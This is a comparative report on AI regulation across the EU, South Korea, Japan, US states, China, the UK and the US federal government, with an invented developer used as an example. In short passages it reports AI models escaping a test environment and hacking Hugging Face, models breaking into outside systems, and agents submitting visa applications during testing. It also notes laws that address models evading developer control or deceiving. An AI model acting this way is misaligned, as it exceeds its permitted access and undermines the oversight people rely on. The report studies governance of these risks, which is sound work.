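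Supervision is still split between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office oversees both the model and the tool when one company makes both. When the Belgian firm builds its tool on another company's model, a national authority oversees the tool and the AI Office oversees the model. The two regulators may then have to work out whether a biased ranking came from the model or from the firm's changes to it.

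### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the law also applies to conduct abroad and leaves much of the technical detail to decrees from the science ministry. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country.

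The law borrows the EU's idea of regulating by risk but bans nothing, according to a comparison of the three laws in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. It centres on *high-impact AI*, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists these fields, which include nuclear safety, drinking water, medical devices, school assessment, and decisions about jobs and loans. Fernhill's CV sorter would qualify, so Fernhill would have to run a risk management plan, explain the tool's results as far as technically possible, protect users and provide for human oversight. It would also have to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI.

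The EU counts anyone who uses an AI system at work, including the Belgian employer, as a deployer. South Korea's law regulates those who develop AI and those who provide products or services with it, according to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. A retailer that only uses a CV sorter it has bought seems to be neither, so the duties would apply to the seller but not to the retailer. This makes the law simpler, but the retailer decides how much weight to give the sorter's ranking, and the seller has little control over that.

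Article 32 of South Korea's law requires developers of the largest models, measured by training computation, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must send the results to the science minister, according to ECIPE's *Korea’s New AI Law*. These requirements resemble those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, although the EU's rules go further on cybersecurity and testing.

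Enforcement is much weaker. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct a breach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$21,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so that companies can adjust. In December 2026 South Korea therefore had binding duties for hiring tools in force, which the EU did not, but it was not yet fining companies that breached them.

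### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025 to get more people using and building AI. The Cabinet Office justified the law by saying that Japan was lagging in developing and using AI and that many citizens were worried about the technology. Officials wanted to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country" and saw strict rules as an obstacle.

Japan's law places most duties on the government. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the official English version, requires the state to write guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and use what it learns to advise companies. The law also creates a headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every other minister, to draw up a national AI plan. It does not list risky uses or single out frontier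 models.

Article 7 says, in translation, that companies "must cooperate" with government measures, but the law attaches no consequence to refusing, and the Future of Privacy Forum treats the duty as a non-binding one to make reasonable efforts. The government may have some informal leverage. Japanese news outlets have reported that it could probably name companies responsible for serious violations, and this might hurt more than a small fine in a business culture that prizes reputation. However, the law does not spell out such a power, and the threat of publicity works best on companies with a reputation to lose in Japan. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that members of parliament heard during the debates that the law should apply to foreign companies too, but it is unclear what would happen to one that refused to cooperate.

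Japan's AI legislation thus places no binding duties on AI companies. Britain has not passed an AI law, but its equality law already covers biased hiring software. A count of countries that have "passed an AI law" would include Japan and leave out Britain, but it would be little help in working out what Fernhill has to do in either country.

| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine practices | None | None |
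| Seller of a CV sorter | Risk management, bias checks, documentation, registration (from December 2027) | Risk management, explanations, human oversight | Should follow guidance |
| Employer using it | Oversight, logs, notice to applicants | Apparently no duties if it only uses the tool | Should follow guidance |
| Developer of a frontier model | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Risk assessment and incident monitoring, with results sent to the minister | Should follow guidance |
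| If a company refuses | Large fines; possible limits on sale | Corrective orders and small fines, after a grace period | Advice and perhaps bad publicity |

### The case for a general law

A general law can give people the same protection whichever sector they deal with. Under the EU Act, a bank, a hospital and a supermarket that use the same CV-sorting software have much the same duties. But both the EU and South Korea concentrate on listed uses and place few requirements on most other systems, so someone harmed by an unlisted use has to rely on older laws.

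Companies also gain from having one set of rules. Without the Act, Fernhill might have faced 27 national laws on hiring software, and the first purpose stated in Article 1 is to improve the EU's internal market. So far, though, the Act has not given companies much certainty. The EU rewrote parts of it and moved its main deadlines before the high-risk duties had started. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that officials should have spent that time on guidance and enforcement. In South Korea, a company has to read the decrees as well as the law to learn its duties.

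The benefit to people affected by AI decisions is easier to see. Under the EU Act, job applicants are told that software played a part, and Article 86 lets someone who has suffered a significant adverse decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The Act itself doesn't provide compensation, so they would still have to seek it under discrimination or data protection law, but they could use what they learn as evidence in court. Neither the notice nor the explanation will be of much use before December 2027. South Korea's law puts the duty to explain on the company supplying the AI, which the applicant probably doesn't know.

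### Objections and replies

#### Cost

Raposo argues that the EU Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the 2026 changes were largely cosmetic. The rules could burden small firms most, because a technical file takes about as long to write for ten customers as for ten thousand. The Act's defenders can point out that small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for their documentation and scale their quality management to their size. These companies still have to reach the same level of protection, so these concessions reduce paperwork more than engineering work. Nobody can properly test the Commission's 2021 cost estimate until companies have to comply.

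#### Rules that date quickly

The EU's own experience supports this objection, since ChatGPT exposed a gap in the draft law nineteen months after the Commission published it. Japan's government argues more generally that detailed rules written in advance for a fast-moving technology soon become obsolete. It prefers guidelines that officials can revise quickly, an approach it calls "agile governance".

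The EU lets the Commission update parts of the Act without passing a new law. The Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk, revise what documentation must contain, and add uses to the high-risk list, but only within areas already listed, such as employment or education. Adding a new area requires the consent of the Parliament and the member states, as did the 2026 ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. South Korea's government has more freedom because it can add new fields by presidential decree. That helps keep the law current but makes it somewhat less predictable. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank generally wary of technology regulation, already finds the law's definitions too broad and its triggers too blunt.

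Guidelines have the opposite problem. Japan can revise its guidelines at any time, but they don't protect anyone from a company that ignores them. The duties in Article 55 may age better than either, because they require developers to look for and reduce systemic risks but don't list every risk in advance.

#### Overlap with product law

A company that makes an AI-based medical device already has to prove its safety under medical device law, and could have to repeat the same tests for a second set of officials. The AI Act lets the company use one technical file and one declaration for both laws. A 2026 amendment also lets the Commission limit the duties that the AI Act adds where product law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties and products this covers. The rules for AI in products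 start in August 2028, so manufacturers should have a year's notice.

EDRi says the amendment weakened the Act, partly by changing its relationship with product law. Whether that change weakened the Act depends largely on how strictly the Commission judges "equal" protection. Medical device law, for example, mainly concerns whether a device is safe and works as intended. A diagnostic tool could meet both requirements while performing worse for some ethnic groups than for others.

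## Passing narrower laws: US states and China

A government can also write a binding rule for one kind of developer or service and leave everyone else under existing law. California, New York and Illinois have done this for companies that develop frontier models, to prevent catastrophes. China has done it for AI services open to the public, mainly to control the content they produce.

### California's SB 53

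Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, among other duties. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report led to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow.

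SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, so it does not cover harms such as bias in a CV sorter, however many people they affect. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

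Anyone who trains a model using more than a set amount of computation is a frontier developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

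The leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine if Fernhill does not follow its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by committing to little in its framework. Fernhill chooses its own danger thresholds, and may relax them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

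The law also protects whistleblowers. Fernhill may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical incidents for telling a manager, the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, Fernhill must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These reports could be more revealing than the published documents, which Fernhill writes itself. Other employees, such as an engineer outside the safety team, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

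### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of one template. All three use the same definitions of catastrophic risk and frontier developer, and much of their wording is identical.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, then amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
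| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027; registration open | Mostly starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Who must comply | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Same | Same |
| Body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
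| Who can sue for breaches | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Main difference | First to take effect | Registration and a dedicated supervisor | Annual independent audit |

New York's bill was originally stricter. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first version required a third-party review of each developer's safety plan and banned firing employees who flag risks. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains neither provision. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are now identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

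New York has gone further than California on supervision. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the act creates an office, known as DIGIT, that can issue regulations and will be funded by developers' fees. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so filing it is not like obtaining a safety licence. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the act can cover companies headquartered elsewhere but normally does not cover businesses that only buy AI applications.

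DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and similar laws, though EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she was still hiring staff. The state is setting up a research centre at Binghamton University, where 80 researchers will test AI systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that the centre will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. If it does this well, New York will have a group of technical experts who can tell a regulator that a framework is weak, which SB 53 did not give California.

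#### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires an annual outside audit, restoring a check that New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audits will not produce results soon, because the law takes effect in two stages and they come in the second (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires Fernhill to hire an auditor with relevant technical expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and Fernhill may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but Fernhill may insist on keeping them on its premises. The auditor then reports on whether Fernhill has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work. Fernhill has 30 days to publish a summary and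 a redacted copy of the report. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, which seems odd because they enforce the law.

An auditor could catch Fernhill claiming to run tests that it skips. But the audit measures compliance with the law and with Fernhill's own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass. Fernhill also picks and pays its auditor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce a frontier AI bill, told a December panel that his colleagues were considering how to prevent that conflict of interest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Keith also reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures, and against which standards, before they require one. Illinois refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards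 and best practices", and few such standards or practices exist for frontier safety.

### China's rules for public AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the company. They do not apply to research or to tools that a company uses only internally.

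A provider must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion of the state. The measures also impose duties similar to those in Europe, such as preventing discrimination, protecting personal data and obtaining training data lawfully.

#### Registration before release

In China, an AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, must undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. The developer first tests its own model, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there also test the model before passing the application to the national regulator. Chinese law calls this process a filing, but it works much like a licence because a developer cannot lawfully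 open the service to the public without completing it. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. An app built on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks to test for, including threats to state power, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. Under it, the developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and reviewers must find at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a list it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

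Since 1 September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead people, and record its origin in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check the metadata and warn users when a post is, or appears to be, AI-generated. These rules help people recognise deepfakes, but they also make it easier for the authorities to trace where content came from.

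#### Severe risks

China has done much less to bind developers on the risks that SB 53 addresses. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommends technical and organisational precautions, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The 2024 testing document also advises developers to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but does not make this a condition of passing.

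China's national legislation has changed less. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no specific tests for frontier developers. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025.

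### One release under two laws

Suppose Fernhill is about to launch a public chatbot built on its next frontier model in California and China, and that China treats Fernhill like a local company.

In California, Fernhill must keep an up-to-date framework on its website and publish the transparency report by the time it launches the model. No government official has to read either document before the launch. If Fernhill's tests show that the model gives some help with biological weapons, the company must summarise that result, though it may redact details for public safety. It can then release the model if its own framework allows it.

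In China, Fernhill would spend weeks or months on the registration. Officials could hold up the launch over the chatbot's answers about Tiananmen Square or the country's leaders, but they would not need to see a test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. If the chatbot passed, Fernhill would also have to label the chatbot's output.

| | California's SB 53 | China's rules for public services |
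|---|---|---|
| Government clearance | None | Registration |
| Main tests | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses | Content, discrimination and individual rights, by a set method |
| What the public can read | Framework and transparency report | An entry in the public register |
| Labels on output | Not part of this law | Required |
| A model used only inside the company | Framework and periodic risk summaries | Exempt |

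China therefore has the stronger procedure, while California's questions are more relevant to severe risk. A government worried about catastrophes could combine the two by requiring officials to examine a model's dangerous capabilities before release, which none of the three US states has done.

### Arguments over narrow laws

Supporters of narrow laws can point to their speed. California's legislature passed SB 53 in less than nine months, and China's rules took effect four months after the first draft. The EU took over three years to pass the AI Act. The comparison slightly favors California, because the vetoed bill had already taken a year, and China, where a regulator could issue the rules without a vote in the legislature. Still, Illinois and New York were able to adopt much of California's text. A state that does so doesn't have to define every risky use of AI in the economy, and the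 text's heaviest duties fall on companies that can easily afford them.

These narrower laws leave much uncovered. The state frontier laws do not protect job applicants rejected by a biased tool, and China's registration rules do not cover a dangerous model that a company is still testing. California's legislature acknowledged another gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

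#### Is there a patchwork?

Levi and colleagues see Illinois as adding to a patchwork of state laws, whereas Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have essentially created a national framework. So far, the second description fits frontier developers better. Fernhill can publish one framework and one transparency report for all three states, though it must follow different reporting deadlines, register in New York and Illinois, and pay for the Illinois audit. Schruers's example of contradictory state laws came from online child safety, where some laws require age checks while restricting the data needed to carry them out. His concern about the cost to small businesses has little force here, since most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

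The differences between state laws could grow as more states pass them. Fiefia's Utah proposal would follow the template, with published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees, but the next state's law might not. The states also collect confidential reports separately. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they share these through an existing platform for financial regulators. At the signing of Illinois's law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois. Mondaq reports that a draft federal bill would instead override state laws on AI development for three years.

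#### Disclosure and conduct

A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing an honest account of weak precautions. The law's supporters expect journalists, customers, investors and rivals to notice, which may push companies to improve. This pressure is weaker when outsiders cannot tell whether a precaution is adequate, or when customers care more about what a model can do than about its safety.

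In July 2026, just over six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

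The suit alleges a public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both are general laws that predate SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. SB 53 provides for fines when a developer fails to publish a document, makes a false statement or departs from its framework, but not for an order to test models more safely. Disclosure may still help the state's case, because Bonta argues in part that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, and he could not argue that if the company had made none.

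## Relying on voluntary agreements: the UK and the US federal government

The UK and the US federal government rely mainly on voluntary promises from companies, like the ones at issue in California's suit against OpenAI. The US once had a binding federal rule that required companies to report on the training and testing of large models, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

### Britain's five principles

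Nobody is legally required to follow the five principles in the March 2023 white paper, so a principle matters only where a regulator can already enforce something similar. Regulators usually can for hiring tools. The table uses the example of a CV sorter made by Fernhill, the invented developer.

| Principle | Meaning | Existing law that covers the CV sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | The system works reliably and resists attack | Data protection law: keep applicants' data accurate and secure |
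| Transparency and explainability | People can find out when and how an organisation uses AI | Data protection law: tell applicants what happens to their data |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate or undermine legal rights | Equality Act 2010 |
| Accountability and governance | Someone is clearly responsible for the system | Data protection law: assess risky uses of data beforehand |
| Contestability and redress | People can challenge a harmful outcome | Human review of significant decisions made by software alone; discrimination claims at a tribunal |

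In early 2024 UK ministers asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, responded by matching each of the government's AI principles to rules it already enforced, so the principles changed very little for banks.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has examined tools much like Fernhill's. In audits the suppliers had agreed to, it found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations in November 2024, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. The regulator can also act without a company's consent. In October 2023 it threatened to stop Snap, the owner of Snapchat, from offering its chatbot in the UK until the company properly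 assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap did a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case the following May. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images of real people that users had made with the Grok chatbot.

Ordinary law therefore applies to AI companies, including foreign ones, when they misuse personal data, discriminate, mislead consumers or spread illegal content. It does much less to control risks before a frontier model is released. No British regulator has the job of checking whether Fernhill's next model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The AI Security Institute checks for such risks, but only because developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let it.

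### American promises and one legal duty

On 21 July 2023, seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect unreleased models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same subjects came into force.

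President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, but one part imposed requirements on companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industries important to national defence. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computation had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of safety tests, and who owned the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them.

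Under this order, Fernhill would have had to hand over a test showing that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon. It could still have released the model the next day, because the order gave officials no power to stop a release. The duty also had a fragile legal basis, because a president can revoke an executive order without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule by 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term. His party had campaigned against the order as a brake on innovation.

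The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, did not replace the reporting duty. It applies primarily to the government, not to private companies. It calls for government experts to evaluate frontier models, but these evaluations depend on developers' willingness to take part.

### Thirty days' access before release

Officials grew more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of a new executive order would have made government vetting mandatory. A later draft made it voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Trump was due to sign that version on 21 May but pulled out, worried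 that it would slow American companies down.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with the 90-day period cut to 30 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that technology companies had lobbied against the earlier wording, as had David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who was formerly the White House "AI czar". Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a launch.

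The arrangement has several steps:

1. Federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, write classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model is likely to qualify.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely.
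4. Officials and the developer then choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

The order never requires Fernhill to do anything. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under the testing programme. The order also defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities, so a Fernhill model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the definition. Sacks expected even models that were good at hacking to escape review unless they represented a "meaningful step-change", which would exclude routine updates to existing models.

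Some free-market critics worried more about favouritism than weakness. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic has sued to overturn the label. A company in that position may find it hard to refuse a government request, even if compliance is voluntary.

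#### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the detailed testing framework by the beginning of August and invited companies to the White House to discuss it, but did not publish the text. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that outsiders could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or even disclose that a test took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman chose to say so.

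In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework published. Stan also noted that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies could therefore prepare for tests that their smaller competitors had not seen.

A nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government promptly produced 132 pages, but screenshots in Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, show that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The two sides then reached an agreement about further documents, but the administration later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

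The government could publish its testing procedure, the kinds of risk it tests for and the names of the models it has tested without revealing the test questions or detailed results. It has good reason to keep those secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on published questions, and detailed results might show attackers which systems are vulnerable.

### The White House accord of September 2026

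In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had broken into outside systems. Trump then invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch on 29 September. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI): Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

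The accord fills about a page and sets out four layers of control. As Infosecurity Magazine describes them, each company should:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not hack into systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
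- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The design comes from finance and other regulated industries, where managers are not the only judges of whether their own controls work. It also marked a change of mind in the White House. Eastland recalls in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" and that officials distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

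The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it also lacks penalties, a federal agency to supervise compliance, and any technical standard for the auditors to apply. The signatories did not promise to publish the auditors' findings or to hold back a model that fails. Several of them had already promised to use outside evaluators, so the accord changed less for them than the ceremony suggested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

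#### From principles to dates

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. At the time, nothing published had given the group a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

Clayton has since acted somewhat like a regulator. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications on a State Department website during testing, the task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and fix it immediately. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, though UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how it would check compliance or punish a refusal. In an October interview, covered in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on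 the Beat’*, Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Because no law backs the October instruction, it is best read as a strongly worded request from an official with whom companies want to stay on good terms.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six signatories agreed those set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The White House says only that companies "will aim to have" the board committees meet by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so Fernhill could hire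 one by 31 December and not have an audit report for a year.

Still, outsiders can check whether the six companies meet the January date by asking each one to name its auditor. A refusal to answer would also be informative.

### The Seoul commitments, Singapore and India

Companies are expected to do less under the accord than they had promised two years earlier. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China.

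Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to set out at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, how it would keep them below that point, and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the companies committed not to develop or deploy the model at all. Outsiders can compare such a framework with the company's later behaviour, although the company still chooses its own thresholds.

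| Arrangement | Who it covers | Main content | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven US companies, later sixteen | Test models before release, protect them from theft, mark AI-generated media | No penalty |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers above a computing threshold | Report on training, security and test results | Breach of a legal duty |
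| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies worldwide | Publish thresholds for intolerable risk; in the extreme, do not deploy | No penalty |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers whose models pass a secret cyber threshold | Give the government up to 30 days' access | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six US companies | Internal controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No penalty |

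Singapore and India have also relied on guidance. Singapore's government published a framework for generative AI in May 2024 and another for AI agents in January 2026. The first covers topics such as testing, incident reporting and the origin of content. The government also offers companies free testing software, which makes the advice easier to follow.

In March 2024 India's technology ministry told online platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to the public, but it dropped the demand within two weeks after start-ups and investors complained. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. India has since required labels on AI-generated content, which suggests that even a government that prefers guidance may legislate on a narrow problem that voters can see.

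### Testing the case for voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that the risks change faster than the law can, that companies know more about their models than officials do, and that officials see models earlier by cooperating with developers than by threatening them. Their argument also depends on companies having a reason to keep a promise when it becomes expensive, and supporters usually say that the threat of legislation provides one.

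#### "Risks change faster than law"

The record largely supports this. ChatGPT's release made the EU's draft law outdated, whereas the Trump administration finished a testing framework about four months after Anthropic warned about Mythos.

But voluntary rules can also weaken quickly. The government's time with a new model fell from 90 days to 30 in less than two weeks, with no vote and no public debate. Legislatures can also act quickly, as California's did with SB 53. That law should be slow to go out of date, because it lets developers choose their own methods of assessing risk. This claim supports flexible rules, but flexible rules can still be binding. A government can put the duty to assess severe risks in a statute and leave the details to guidance that officials revise every year.

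#### "Companies hold the knowledge"

Fernhill's engineers know how they trained the model, where it behaves strangely and which safeguards they had to abandon. An official writing technical requirements without their help would probably get many wrong. Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance, where regulators and banks developed risk models together.

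However, those regulators also had the legal power to demand figures that banks preferred to keep private. While it was in force, Executive Order 14110 similarly required companies by law to share their knowledge with the government.

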